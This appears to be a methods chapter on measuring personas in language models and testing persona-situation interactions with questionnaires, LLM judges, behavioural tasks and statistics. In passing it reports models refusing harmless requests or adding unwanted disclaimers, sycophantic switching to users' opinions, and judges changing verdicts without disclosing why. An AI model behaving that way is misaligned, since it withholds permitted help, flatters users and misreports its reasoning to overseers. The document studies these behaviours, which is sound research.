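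In *LLMs Aren't Human* (2026), Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues compared models' responses to personality tests with six defining characteristics of personality and concluded that the responses fully met none of them. This is a strong case against saying that a model has a personality as a person does, but a weaker one against using the Big Five to describe a model's text. Psychologists derived the five traits largely from the words people use to describe one another. Models learn from text full of those words, persona cues are written in them, and users rely on them when they call an assistant cold or anxious.

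Human trait concepts may fit language models poorly, so another response is to develop traits specifically for models. Contreras wrote 300 items about behaviour such as refusing harmless requests and adding unwanted disclaimers, then gave them to 25 models. The answers formed five factors, which Contreras named responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity. These factors did not match the Big Five, and each had an alpha of at least .93. But the new traits did not make the models' self-descriptions accurate. When 151 people rated samples of the models' writing on the same five qualities, the average correlation between the questionnaire scores and the ratings was only .09. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as much less guarded than the average model, while the raters judged it slightly more guarded.

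Experimenters have to settle more of this dispute for some claims than for others. They can say that a cue makes an assistant describe itself as more sociable if the trait estimate rises, the bias estimate does not, and the result holds for new wordings. To say that the cue makes the assistant more extraverted, they also need evidence from its behaviour. Big Five questionnaires have a poor record of predicting behaviour. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026) found almost no relation between the scores of 11 models and their behaviour in four tasks, even when the questionnaire and the task were part of the same conversation.

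## Scenario choices, rated conversations and behaviour as trait measures

An experimenter can measure a model's traits by having it choose between actions in a written scenario, having a judge rate its conversations, or recording what it does in a task, instead of asking it to describe itself. Errors in these measures can create or hide an interaction between persona and situation.

### Choosing an action

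Lee, Lim and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Have Distinct and Consistent Personality?*, introduced TRAIT, a test with 8,000 multiple-choice questions. They started from 71 questionnaire items on the Big Five and three socially harmful traits, including narcissism. GPT-4 expanded these into 1,600 more specific descriptions and wrote five scenarios for each, using a database of everyday events. For example:

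1. The item "I'm outgoing and sociable" led to the description "I prefer sociable hobbies to quiet, solitary ones".
2. In one scenario for this description, someone who walks to clear their mind finds that inviting friends makes the walks less peaceful, and asks what to do.
3. Two of the four options are sociable (keep walking with friends, or invite a new friend to a mindfulness class) and two are solitary.

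The score is the average, over two orderings, of the probabilities the model gives to the four options. Since there is no statement to agree with, a tendency to agree with everything doesn't raise the score, but a preference for options in certain positions can still affect it. Across eight models, including GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 8B, swapping the high and low options changed about a third of the answers to the Big Five questions. Reversing the scale of the BFI changed 62 per cent of the answers.

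Each description has five scenarios, which show how much a model's answers vary. The models chose the high-trait answer in two or three of the five scenarios for 53.1 per cent of extraversion descriptions and 51.9 per cent of agreeableness descriptions. For narcissism, the answers were all high or all low for 61.2 per cent of descriptions. Lee and colleagues conclude that a model's personality depends heavily on the situation. But five tosses of a fair coin give two or three heads 62.5 per cent of the time, so a model that chose at random would seem even more sensitive to situations. Distinguishing sensitivity to situations from random choice requires rewordings of each scenario and new scenarios of the same type. TRAIT doesn't group its scenarios by features such as partner or stakes, so an experimenter would have to group them before using them in a crossed design.

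It is also unclear what a choice measures. In the walking example, the model is advising someone else, and a reserved adviser might still recommend company. The trait is also easy to spot. In a sample of 200 items, two psychologists correctly identified options as high or low on the trait 97.5 per cent of the time. Contreras gave 25 models both direct statements and scenario questions about the same tendencies, and the models' rankings on the two formats were unrelated (average correlation −.07).

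### The probability of ready-made replies

Song and colleagues measured how likely eight open models were to produce particular replies to real questions, without asking the models to choose. They used 104 questions from chatbot conversations and advice forums, each with five replies. In earlier work, 681 people had rated how closely each reply matched their own thinking. A reply counted as agreeable, for example, if agreeable people tended to identify with it.

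The researchers ranked the five traits by the probability of the replies associated with each and compared this ranking with those from the questionnaires. The 44-item BFI and a 10-item version ranked the traits similarly, with an average correlation of .77. The rankings from replies correlated with those from the two questionnaires at only .26 and .11. A ranking of only five traits is very unstable, and the correlation between replies and the 44-item BFI ranged from −.50 for Gemma 3 27B to .90 for Qwen3 235B. But ten personal values showed a similar gap, with correlations of .74 between questionnaires and about .3 between questionnaires and replies.

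In these rankings, replies for different traits often belong to different queries, so a trait may rank low because its replies are long or unusually worded. Correcting for length did not close the gap. Comparing personas avoids this problem because the replies stay the same and only the cue changes. Song and colleagues gave seven of the models demographic personas, such as young or right-wing, and compared the resulting shifts in values with real differences between groups in the European Social Survey. The cosine similarity between the two, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated, averaged .60 for the longer values questionnaire and −.03 for the replies. The personas changed the probabilities of the replies, but not in the way that the human groups differ. A cue that describes a Big Five trait directly might do better.

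### Rating conversations

A judge model receives a transcript, a description of the trait and instructions for scoring. *Large Language Model Agent Personality and Response Appropriateness* (2025) described a Gemini model in its prompt as an "intelligent and unbiased judge in personality detection" and had it label an OpenAI model's answers as introvert or extrovert, with a reason of at most 50 characters. With only two labels, a persona cue's effect may look unchanged even if it weakens in a negotiation. A 1-to-5 scale captures more, particularly if the prompt describes the behaviour that deserves a 1 or a 5. The prompt should also specify whose lines to rate, as *Personality, Role, and Expressive Style in Large Language Models* did, and let the judge report that there is too little evidence. Without that option, the judge may count a line such as "Your refund is 40 euros" as a sign of introversion.

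Language-model judges are better at distinguishing the two ends of a trait than at distinguishing one trait from another. Li, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Understand Personality?*, tested judges on replies written to express a known trait. GPT-5.4 scored a reply higher against the correct description than against its opposite 97.0 per cent of the time. In a harder test, it had to rank each correct pairing of reply and description above two pairings that involved a different trait, and it did so in only 44.6 per cent of cases.

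This result somewhat exaggerates the confusion. A warm reply written to show agreeableness may also sound extraverted, so some of the pairings counted as wrong are reasonable. Ties also count as failures. GPT-5.4 scored 78.9 per cent on the individual comparisons. If there were no ties, that score would mean the correct pairing came first at least 57.8 per cent of the time.

Li and colleagues propose PRISM, which asks the judge separately about how a reply frames the task, its stance towards the other person and its style. For each question, PRISM reads the judge's probability that the reply matches the persona, then averages the three probabilities. With Qwen2.5 as the judge, this raised success on the hard test from 36.5 to 68.2 per cent. Some of the gain must come from breaking ties, since the score on individual comparisons rose only from 71.7 to 80.9 per cent. Whatever the method, the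 judge should rate all five traits, because the effect of a cue for agreeableness may otherwise be mistaken for an effect on extraversion.

Judges may also disagree with one another. In *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026), four open models rated the same answers to factual questions, and their agreement was only .235 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Averaging the judges' scores reduces the effect of such disagreement but not of errors the judges share, so researchers also compare judges' ratings with people's.

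These comparisons vary in how demanding they are. In *Persistent Personas?* (2025), one of the authors rated 50 items on the Big Five and gave the same score as the judge for 62 per cent of them and a score within one point for 88 per cent. Two raters who picked 3, 4 or 5 at random would be within one point of each other 78 per cent of the time, so the second figure is less impressive than it sounds. In *The Severance Problem* (2026), two people chose the better response from each pair, which is usually easier than scoring each response. They picked the one that the judge had scored higher in 194 of 200 choices.

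Contreras had three judges (Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) score the 25 models' writing on the same five traits as the human raters. Human and judge ratings correlated at .51 on average. The judges relied heavily on length when rating verbosity, and their scores correlated with word count at .87, compared with .44 for people. If extraverted replies are long in a chat and short in a negotiation, a similar bias could produce an interaction between persona and situation in extraversion ratings. For responsiveness, the models' self-reports correlated with the judges' ratings at .53 but with human ratings at only .18. Agreement between a questionnaire and a judge is therefore weak evidence that the questionnaire matches what people see.

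### What the judge should know

The judge should not see the persona cue, because a judge that reads "you are extraverted" may find extraversion in an ordinary reply. *The Severance Problem* hid its system prompts from the judge for this reason. Reading the judge's explanations is a poor way to check whether the cue influenced its rating. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) added irrelevant details to prompts, such as where a text came from, and found that judges including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash often changed their verdicts without mentioning those details.

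It is harder to decide whether to tell the judge about the situation. People tend to explain behaviour by character and overlook circumstances, which psychologists call the fundamental attribution error. A judge that isn't told about the refund dispute may make the same mistake and treat businesslike replies as a sign of introversion. If the judge is told, it may correct for the dispute, which can remove a real interaction between persona and situation from the ratings.

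In the invented example, the assistant in the negotiation scored 2.8 without the cue and 3.4 with it. Suppose the judge is told that the negotiation is a dispute and raises the 3.4 to 4.4, because even a few jokes seem remarkable in a dispute, but leaves the 2.8 unchanged. The effect of the cue is now 1.6 in both situations, so the interaction has disappeared even though the transcripts are the same. If the judge had raised both scores by the same amount, the interaction would still be −1.0.

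Something similar may explain why Han, Kwon and Gratch found an interaction in the rescue task when they used a classifier without context, but not when they used a judge with a description of the task. The size of the correction may also depend on the judge. *Talent or Luck?* (2025) asked models to explain people's successes and failures, and found that smaller models more often attributed them to circumstances and larger ones to the person.

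Neither kind of score is wrong, since one describes the impression a reply makes and the other compares it with what is normal in the situation. But the comparison is more transparent if the researcher makes it instead of the judge. The judge rates the text as it stands, and the researcher then subtracts the uncued assistant's average score in the same situation, much as Mischel and Shoda did with the children at camp. This subtraction doesn't change the interaction between cue and situation. The transcript will often reveal the situation anyway, so it is worth rating a subset both with and without a description of the situation to see whether the interaction changes.

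### People as raters

In *Can LLM “Self-report”?*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2024) crossed 100 persona descriptions with five tasks to make 500 chatbots based on GPT-4o. Each chatbot had one participant, who completed a task with it and then rated its personality on a 15-item questionnaire. The table shows how much higher the ratings were, on a 1-to-5 scale, for chatbots with a high cue for a trait than for those with a low cue.

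| Task | Extraversion | Agreeableness | Conscientiousness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job interview | 0.30 | 2.63 | 0.40 |
| Public service | 1.44 | 2.40 | 1.14 |
| Social support | 0.43 | 2.63 | −0.04 |
| Travel planning | 1.17 | 1.77 | 1.40 |
| Guided learning | 0.30 | 2.67 | 0.03 |

People noticed the agreeableness cue in every task but the conscientiousness cue only in some. The exact effect sizes are uncertain because each average comes from ten chatbots with one rater each. Based on the reported spread of ratings, the extraversion effects for job interviews and public service each have a standard error of about 0.3. The difference between them, 1.14, is about two and a half times its standard error of 0.45, but these are the smallest and largest of five effects, which makes a large difference more likely by chance.

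The chatbots also completed three personality questionnaires outside the tasks. Scores on the questionnaires correlated strongly with each other, at about .85 on average, but less strongly with the human ratings, at .58 for agreeableness and between .20 and .33 for the other traits. Even a reliable questionnaire, if given outside the tasks, can't show that a persona is more apparent in travel planning than in a job interview.

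### Recording what the model does

Behavioural tasks reduce the need for a judge, but the experimenter still has to decide what the recorded behaviour means.

*The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) measures sycophancy with moral dilemmas that have no correct answer. The model answers a dilemma, then gets it again with an opposing opinion from the user. The score is how often it switches to the user's side. Some models also change their answers when asked the same question twice, so the test needs a control without the opinion. If a model switches 30 per cent of the time after an opposing opinion and 12 per cent of the time without one, only 18 percentage points are due to the user's opinion. A persona cue that makes answers less consistent would raise the score without making the model more sycophantic.

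The same researchers measured risk taking with the Columbia Card Task, in which a player decides how many of 32 cards to turn over. Good cards earn points and bad ones lose them, so turning over more cards counts as taking more risk. But the number also reflects arithmetic. Suppose three of the cards are bad, a good card earns 10 points, and a bad card costs 50 and ends the round. After *n* good cards, the next card is worth turning over on average if

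10 × (29 − *n*) > 50 × 3

which holds while *n* is below 14. A model that turns over 14 cards may be calculating well, while one that turns over 20 may be bold or bad at probability. Varying the points and the number of bad cards helps to separate the two, because a player who calculates will adjust to the odds.

In a negotiation, the experimenter can record concessions. A simple score is the distance the assistant moves from its opening offer, divided by the distance it could have moved:

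concession = (final offer − opening offer) / (highest permitted offer − opening offer)

If an assistant may refund up to 100 euros, opening at 20 and finishing at 60 gives a score of 0.5, while opening at 60 and staying there gives 0, although the customer receives the same amount. The opening and final offers are therefore worth reporting as well. The assistant also has no reason to concede if the customer accepts early, so a scripted customer is useful.

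### Persona cues in self-reports and behaviour

*The Personality Illusion* tested whether a cue that changes self-reports also changes behaviour. It covered 12 models, including Qwen2.5 1.5B, Llama 3.1 405B, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o. Each model completed the questionnaires and tasks with its default prompt and with three styles of persona prompt. The study then measured how well each score could be used to predict whether the persona was present.

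For the agreeable persona, a one-standard-deviation increase in self-reported agreeableness multiplied the odds that the persona was present by about 50 (coefficient 3.95). The same increase in sycophancy multiplied the odds by 1.03, which was not significant. Sycophancy results varied by prompt style, with a small but significant effect in one style. A persona with strong self-control clearly raised self-reported self-control but had no reliable effect on the card task. Without personas, about 24 per cent of the links between self-reported traits and behaviour were significant. Of those, 52 per cent were in the direction found in people, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance.

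This is good evidence that a shift in self-reports does not guarantee a matching shift in behaviour, but it doesn't show that persona cues never change behaviour. The analysis estimated one effect across all the models, so opposite effects in different models could have cancelled out. The default assistants may also have been agreeable already. Bose's one-sentence cues changed how often gpt-oss-120B and Llama 3.3 70B conformed, perhaps because the cues almost described the behaviour being tested.

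How closely the questionnaire matches the task also matters. Kocielnik and colleagues found that Big Five scores barely predicted behaviour, but questions about specific intentions, such as whether the model intends to turn over cards carefully in this game, predicted it better. They tested 11 models, including Claude 4.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1, and put the questions and the task either in one conversation or in two separate ones. The table gives the average correlation, within each model, between its answers about intentions or attitudes and its behaviour.

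| Task | Same conversation | Separate conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty about confidence | .67 | .53 |
| Sycophancy | .47 | −.07 |
| Risk taking | .22 | .12 |
| Implicit bias | −.59 | −.66 |

For sycophancy, the relation between self-reports and behaviour vanished when the questions and the task were in separate conversations. Self-reports changed little between the two arrangements (they correlated at .59), but sycophantic behaviour in one was unrelated to that in the other (−.02), and in Qwen 235B the correlation was −.96. Asking models about a way of behaving led them to adopt it, so the questionnaire changed the behaviour it was supposed to predict. Honesty and implicit bias depended less on what came earlier in the conversation. The negative correlations for implicit bias mean that models with stronger intentions to avoid bias showed more of it.

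These runs differed only in temperature, random seed and system prompt, so they may have varied too little to reveal a correlation. Kocielnik and colleagues therefore repeated the test with 30 varied personas. Self-reports became more consistent between the two arrangements in 75 per cent of the combinations of model and task, but they did not become better predictors of behaviour. In separate conversations, the correlation between self-reports and behaviour rose only from −.07 to .09 for sycophancy and fell from .53 to .38 for honesty.

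### Choosing measures for a crossed experiment

Suppose the refund experiment adds a questionnaire at the end of each conversation. The judge's figures come from the original example, and the questionnaire figures are also invented.

| Measure | Effect of the cue in the chat | Effect in the negotiation | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | 1.5 | 1.4 | −0.1 |
| Judge | 1.6 | 0.6 | −1.0 |

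The cue works equally well in both situations according to the questionnaire, but negotiating removes most of its effect according to the judge's ratings. A researcher using only one of these measures would miss this difference. Together, the results suggest that the assistant still describes itself as outgoing during a negotiation but acts that way much less.

An evaluation therefore needs at least two measures, and it can treat the measure as a third factor alongside the cue and the situation. The difference between the two interactions, −0.9, is then a three-way interaction, which shows how much the interaction between cue and situation depends on the measure used. One point on a questionnaire may not be equivalent to one point on a judge's rating, so the analyst should divide each measure by the standard deviation of its uncued scores before comparing them.

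The best measures to combine are ones unlikely to share errors. A questionnaire and a judge are a weak pair, since they agreed closely on responsiveness in Contreras's data. Pairing the judge with a count of concessions is better, but these two also measure different things, so if they disagree, the cue may have changed the assistant's tone without changing its decisions.

The measures should also not affect one another. The experimenter can copy the conversation at the point of interest, give the questionnaire in one copy and continue the task in the other. The model then answers the questionnaire from within the situation, but the questions cannot influence its behaviour in the task.

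Human ratings are expensive, so most experiments will collect them for only a sample of conversations. That sample should cover every condition, because a judge that scores half a point too high only for extraverted assistants in chats produces a false interaction of −0.5.

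## Testing whether an interaction is present

An interaction is a difference between the sizes of two effects, so it depends on how the scale measures them. A one-point difference near the top of a judge's scale may represent a larger or smaller difference in the trait than a one-point difference in the middle. The experimenter therefore has to consider the scale before running any statistical test.

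### How the scale can create or remove an interaction

Suppose an assistant picks the more sociable of two actions in 50 per cent of negotiations and 90 per cent of chats, and an extraversion cue raises these rates to 88 and 98.5 per cent. In percentage points, the cue has a much larger effect in negotiations. But statistical models of yes-or-no choices usually use log odds, ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) for a rate *p*.

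| | Rate without the cue | Rate with the cue | Effect in percentage points | Effect in log odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negotiation | 0.50 | 0.88 | 38 | 2.0 |
| Chat | 0.90 | 0.985 | 8.5 | 2.0 |
| Interaction | | | about 30 | 0 |

Both calculations are correct. A developer who wants to know how many more conversations will contain a sociable choice can use the 30-point interaction. The same figure may mislead a researcher who wants to know whether the cue affects the model equally strongly in both situations, because a rate of 90 per cent has little room to rise.

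Whether an interaction is absent also depends on the scale. In Han, Kwon and Gratch's experiment, agreeableness made a 20-point difference to agreement in both the rescue task (70 against 90 per cent) and the refund dispute (0 against 20 per cent), so there is no interaction in percentage points. In log odds, the effect is 1.35 in the rescue task but infinite in the refund dispute, because a rate of zero has log odds of minus infinity.

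Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, illustrated this with an imagined memory experiment in which recall fell faster over time in one condition than in another. Loftus drew four curves that could link the quality of a memory to the chance of recalling it. On all four, a better memory is always more likely to be recalled. Under two of the curves, the memories themselves also faded faster in the first condition. Under the third they faded equally fast in both conditions, and under the fourth they faded more slowly in the first.

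Only some interactions are open to this doubt. Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011), in *On the interpretation of removable interactions*, call an interaction *removable* if rescaling the scores without changing their order could eliminate it. A two-by-two interaction is removable when the cue shifts scores in the same direction in both situations and the situation shifts them in the same direction with and without the cue. If either factor's effect changes direction, the interaction is nonremovable. Researchers seldom make this distinction. Wagenmakers and colleagues classified 66 significant interactions from the 2008 volume of a psychology journal and found only four nonremovable.

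The extraverted assistant's interaction is removable, because the cue raises its score in both situations (from 3.0 to 4.6 in the chat and from 2.8 to 3.4 in the negotiation) and negotiating lowers it with or without the cue. But a rescaling would remove the interaction only if the distance from 3.4 to 4.6 represented no more extraversion than the distance from 2.8 to 3.0. That is hard to believe, especially as rating scales tend to compress differences near the top, which would make the true interaction larger than it appears. It is therefore worth checking what a rescaling would have to assume before dismissing a removable interaction.

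Han and colleagues' neuroticism result appears to be a nonremovable interaction, since the high-neuroticism cue lowered agreement in the dispute and raised it in the rescue task. However, the reversal probably depends on a single dialogue. To claim a reversal, a researcher should show that the confidence interval for the cue's effect lies entirely above zero in one situation and entirely below zero in the other.

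Wagenmakers and colleagues also describe matching, a design that avoids the problem. In a persona experiment, the researcher would choose chats and negotiations in which the uncued assistant has the same average score. If the cued averages then differ, the cue's effects differ between the two situations on every scale that preserves order. The researcher should confirm the match with new samples, because scenarios chosen for their pilot scores will match less well when the model answers again. If matching is impractical, the researcher can repeat the analysis on several plausible scales and report whether the interaction remains.

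### Saturation

When scores reach the end of the scale, equal effects can look like an interaction. For example, suppose a cue always adds 1.5 points of extraversion, and the judge's scale stops at 5. In a negotiation, the score rises from 2.8 to 4.3. When the assistant is planning a party, the score should rise from 4.2 to 5.7, but the judge can give at most 5. The recorded effects are 1.5 and 0.8, so the scale limit alone creates an interaction of −0.7. The distortion begins before the average reaches 5, because individual replies reach the limit first.

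*The Granularity Gap* (2026), for example, tested how often eight Gemini models, from versions 2.0 to 3.0, challenged prompts designed to elicit flattery or false agreement. Adding a one-sentence instruction raised the rate from 57.46 to 99.75 per cent for praise-seeking prompts and from 96.74 to 99.81 per cent for validation-seeking prompts. The gain for praise-seeking prompts was 14 times as large in percentage points (42.3 against 3.1), but only twice as large in log odds (5.7 against 2.9).

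Log odds do not solve the problem, however. A rate of 99.75 per cent means one failure in 400 responses, and a second failure would have cut the gain in log odds from 5.7 to 5.0. When rates are this close to 0 or 100 per cent, the data contain too little information to compare effects on any scale.

Experimenters should therefore report the share of scores at each end of the scale in every condition. In some comparisons from one published experiment (covered in a later section), every score with the neuroticism cue was at the maximum. If a pilot shows many scores at the limit, a finer scale can help, as can the milder cues and less clear-cut choices already mentioned. After data collection, the best option is to limit the claim to conditions where scores had room to move in both directions.

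### Analysis of variance and omega squared

Once the scale is settled, the traditional test is analysis of variance (ANOVA). It divides the variation in scores into a part for each main effect, a part for the interaction, and a remainder for differences within conditions. In the extraverted assistant example, suppose the judge scores 20 replies in each of the four conditions, and the variance within conditions is 0.50.

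1. The overall average is 3.45. The cue's main effect is 1.1, so it moves each score 0.55 above or below this average. Its *sum of squares* is 80 × 0.55² = 24.2.
2. Negotiating has a main effect of −0.7, which gives 80 × 0.35² = 9.8.
3. Adding the two main effects predicts each condition's average with an error of 0.25, which gives 80 × 0.25² = 5.0 for the interaction.
4. Dividing each sum of squares by its degrees of freedom, the number of independent comparisons it contains, gives a mean square. Dividing that by the mean square within conditions gives *F*, which should be close to 1 if there is no effect.

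| Source | Sum of squares | Degrees of freedom | *F* | ω² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cue | 24.2 | 1 | 48.4 | 0.31 |
| Situation | 9.8 | 1 | 19.6 | 0.12 |
| Cue × situation | 5.0 | 1 | 10.0 | 0.06 |
| Within conditions | 38.0 | 76 | | |
| Total | 77.0 | 79 | | |

An *F* of 10.0 for the interaction has a *p*-value of about .002, so an *F* at least this large would occur in about one experiment in 500 if there were no interaction.

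The last column, omega squared, estimates the share of the total variance that comes from each effect:

ω² = (sum of squares for the effect − its degrees of freedom × mean square within conditions) / (total sum of squares + mean square within conditions)

For the interaction, this is (5.0 − 1 × 0.50) / (77.0 + 0.50) = 0.058. The subtraction removes the variation expected from noise alone. When *F* is below 1, the estimate is negative, and researchers usually report it as zero. *Personality, Role, and Expressive Style in Large Language Models* does this for an interaction with an *F* of 0.51.

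Omega squared makes interactions look small. In points, this interaction (1.0) is nearly as large as the cue's main effect (1.1), but its omega squared is less than a fifth as large. A main effect of 1.1 moves each condition by 0.55, but an interaction of 1.0 moves each one by only 0.25, and squaring widens the gap. A noisier judge also lowers every omega squared, and a stronger cue raises the cue's share and lowers the shares of the other effects. A paper should therefore report the interaction in points, with a confidence interval, as well as its omega squared.

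### Repeated samples from one prompt

The *F* test above compares the interaction with variation among replies to the same prompts. So if each condition has only one prompt, a significant result applies only to those four prompts, however many replies the model gives.

*Personality, Role, and Expressive Style* used GPT-5.2 to generate 20 dialogues for each combination of cue, role and style, and treated each dialogue as one observation. According to the paper, its tests therefore concern variation across generated dialogues. These tests are good evidence about the particular salesperson prompt it used but weak evidence about sales conversations in general.

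*From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) explains that replies generated in fresh contexts can be independent draws from one model's distribution of answers to a prompt, but they are not independent in the way that different human participants are. Treating them as participants makes the sample seem larger than it is, sometimes much larger. In one part of *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), 670 judged responses came from only 52 distinct prompts, so the researchers averaged within each prompt before running any tests.

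The same approach gives a simple and valid test for a persona-situation interaction. For each scenario, the analyst subtracts the average uncued score from the average cued score, then uses a *t*-test to compare these differences between chat and negotiation scenarios. With 25 scenarios of each type, the test has 50 observations, however many replies the model generated. Lin (2025), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, notes that such averaging is mathematically equivalent to a more complex multilevel model when every group has the same number of observations.

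The models tested are also a sample of a kind, but usually a very small one. Lin advises treating results from fewer than about five models as descriptions of those models only. An experimenter with three models should analyse each one separately or include the model as another factor.

### A mixed model

Averaging is awkward when scores vary across both scenarios and wordings, or when some replies are missing. A *mixed model* handles both cases. It combines fixed effects, which are the same for every scenario and wording, with random effects, which describe how individual scenarios and wordings deviate from the fixed effects.

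Let *P* be +½ with the extraversion cue and −½ without it, and let *S* be +½ in a negotiation and −½ in a chat. Suppose the wordings come in matched pairs, each with one extraverted text and one neutral text in the same style. Then

score = β₀ + β₁*P* + β₂*S* + β₃*PS* + (*u*₀ + *u*₁*P*) + (*w*₀ + *w*₁*P* + *w*₂*S* + *w*₃*PS*) + ε

| Term | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| β₀ | Average over the four conditions | 3.45 |
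| β₁ | Main effect of the cue | 1.1 |
| β₂ | Main effect of negotiating | −0.7 |
| β₃ | Interaction | −1.0 |
| *u*₀ | How much higher or lower this scenario scores than others of its type | varies |
| *u*₁ | How much stronger or weaker the cue is in this scenario | varies |
| *w*₀ | How much higher or lower this pair of wordings scores than other pairs | varies |
| *w*₁ | How much stronger or weaker the cue is in this pair | varies |
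| *w*₂, *w*₃ | How this pair changes the effect of negotiating and the interaction | varies |
| ε | Remaining randomness in the model's reply and the judge's score | varies |

The terms *u*₀ and *w*₀ are random intercepts, and the other *u* and *w* terms are random slopes. The software estimates how much each one varies and uses those estimates to calculate the standard error of β₃.

The meaning of β₁ depends on how the analyst codes the conditions. If *P* and *S* are coded as 0 and 1 instead of −½ and +½, β₁ is the cue's effect in the chat alone (1.6), while β₃ stays at −1.0. A reader who mistakes 1.6 for the main effect will overestimate it by almost half.

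Scenarios and wordings need different slopes because they fit into the design differently. *Random effects structure for testing interactions in linear mixed-effects models* (Barr, 2013) gives the rule that a model should include a slope for the highest-order combination of the tested factors that varies within a unit. Each scenario appears with and without the cue but belongs to only one situation type, so it needs a persona slope. Each pair of wordings appears with and without the cue in both situation types, so it also needs a slope for the product *PS*. A persona slope alone could not account for the cue's effect weakening in negotiations under one wording but not another.

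In lme4, a widely used package for the statistical language R, the model is

`score ~ persona * situation + (1 + persona | scenario) + (1 + persona * situation | wording)`

This is a lot to estimate from five pairs of wordings, and the software may fail to find a stable solution. In Barr's simulations, a model that kept only the slope for the combination under test performed about as well as the full one, which suggests that a simplified model here should keep *u*₁ and *w*₃. Another option is to treat the five pairs as fixed and limit the conclusion to them.

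### Choices and ratings

For yes-or-no outcomes, the statistical model predicts the log odds of a yes. Fang, Xu and colleagues (2025) used a model of this general kind in *The Personalization Trap* to test how facts about a user affect a language model's understanding of emotions. They crossed four characteristics, including age and gender, to make 81 user profiles, then modelled the probability of a correct answer with a random effect for each question.

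The interaction from such a model is hard to interpret in log odds. *Tracing the ongoing emergence of human-like reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports an interaction of −3.19 in log odds between the type of prompt and whether a person or a language model answered. Since e^−3.19 is about 0.04, the factor by which the experimental prompt multiplied the odds of a correct answer was about 1/24 as large for language models as for people. The size of this difference in percentage points depends on the starting rates. The analyst should therefore use the fitted model to predict the rate in all four conditions, then report the interaction in percentage points as well.

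Rates of exactly 0 or 100 per cent are a problem for logistic models because their log odds are infinite. Without a persona cue, gpt-oss-120B never conformed in PsyAgentBench's blind conformity task, so an ordinary logistic model can't sensibly estimate any effect relative to that condition. A Bayesian model with a prior that makes enormous effects unlikely will give a finite estimate, but one that depends partly on the prior. The percentage-point difference is still easy to state and is often the better summary.

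A judge's 1-to-5 ratings are ordinal, meaning that a 4 is higher than a 3 but the gaps between ratings need not be equal. A *proportional-odds model* estimates a separate cut-point between each pair of adjacent ratings:

log odds of a score above *k* = persona, situation and random effects − *c*ₖ

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) used such models to compare how far people with and without a language model progressed through the steps of a laboratory task. Because these models use cut-points, they do not require equal gaps between scores, but they do require the cue to multiply the odds of passing each cut-point by the same factor. This requirement is not met if, for example, a cue turns many 4s into 5s but leaves the 1s and 2s unchanged. Fitting a separate yes-or-no model at each cut-point will reveal the problem. For an average over dozens of questionnaire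 items, an ordinary linear model is usually adequate unless the scores are close to the ends of the scale.

### Common errors and their remedies

Researchers often infer an interaction when an effect is significant in one situation and not in another, but this pattern does not establish one. Suppose the cue raises extraversion by 0.50 in chats and 0.30 in negotiations, each with a standard error of 0.20. The effect is significant in chats (*p* = .01) but not in negotiations (*p* = .13). This does not show that the cue works only in chats, because the difference between the two effects is 0.20 with a standard error of 0.28 (*p* = .48), which is compatible with equal effects.

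*Claims of sex-dependent effects in the behavioral and brain sciences* (Olivier, Brown and colleagues, 2026) measured how common this error is in a neighbouring field, using 200 papers whose titles claimed that an effect differed between males and females. In 111 papers, the researchers had tested each sex separately and treated the difference in significance as a difference in effect. In another 18, they had tested the interaction, found it was not significant and made the claim anyway. Only 48 papers had a suitable test that supported the title. The remedy is to test the interaction directly and report its size and confidence interval.

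Testing five traits without correction creates a different problem. If a cue interacts with the situation on none of the Big Five, and the five tests are independent, the chance that at least one will be significant is 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23 per cent. Holm's correction deals with this by comparing the smallest *p*-value with .05/5, the next with .05/4 and so on, stopping at the first failure. For example:

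| Trait | *p*-value | Holm threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | .004 | .010 | significant |
| Agreeableness | .012 | .0125 | significant |
| Conscientiousness | .030 | .0167 | not significant |
| Neuroticism | .040 | not reached | not significant |
| Openness | .200 | not reached | not significant |

Without the correction, four traits would have counted as significant. Confidence intervals need a correction too. With five traits, 99 per cent intervals keep the chance that one or more intervals exclude the true value to at most 5 per cent.

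A correction for multiple comparisons should cover every test that could have supported the main claim. *Personality, Role, and Expressive Style* reports a three-way ANOVA for each trait, with seven effects in each, for a total of 35 tests. All but one of these effects would survive Holm's correction because most of the *p*-values were very small. Weaker results often would not survive it. Lin recommends naming a few primary comparisons in advance, applying Holm's correction to those, and labelling everything else exploratory.

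Omitting random slopes makes an interaction look more certain than it is. Suppose each situation type has five scenarios, with 50 samples per persona in each, and the cue has these effects:

- Chats: 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3 (average 1.1)
- Negotiations: 0.4, 0.5, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.2 (average 0.8)

If scores for the same prompt have a standard deviation of 0.6, a model with only random intercepts gives a standard error of about 0.08 for the difference of −0.3, so the difference is highly significant. But the negotiations vary so much that a new set of five could easily average 1.1. Comparing the ten scenario effects gives a standard error of 0.17, and the difference is no longer significant.

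Barr simulated experiments with 24 units and no true interaction. When the statistical model left out the necessary random slope, the interaction was significant in 17 per cent of experiments with four observations per unit in each condition, and in 40 per cent with 16. With the slope included, the figure was about 6 per cent. Collecting more samples without including the slope therefore produced more false positives, a particular danger with language models because samples are so easy to collect. *How LLMs Comprehend Temporal Meaning in Narratives* (2025) tested an interaction with only a random intercept for each narrative. Its *F* of 661.5 may be large enough to remain significant if slopes were added, but an *F* of 6 from the same kind of model would be weak evidence of an interaction.

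A non-significant interaction does not show that the interaction is absent. For example, an estimate of −0.1 with a standard error of 0.25 has a 95 per cent interval from −0.59 to 0.39. That interval includes −0.5, an interaction large enough to matter to most developers.

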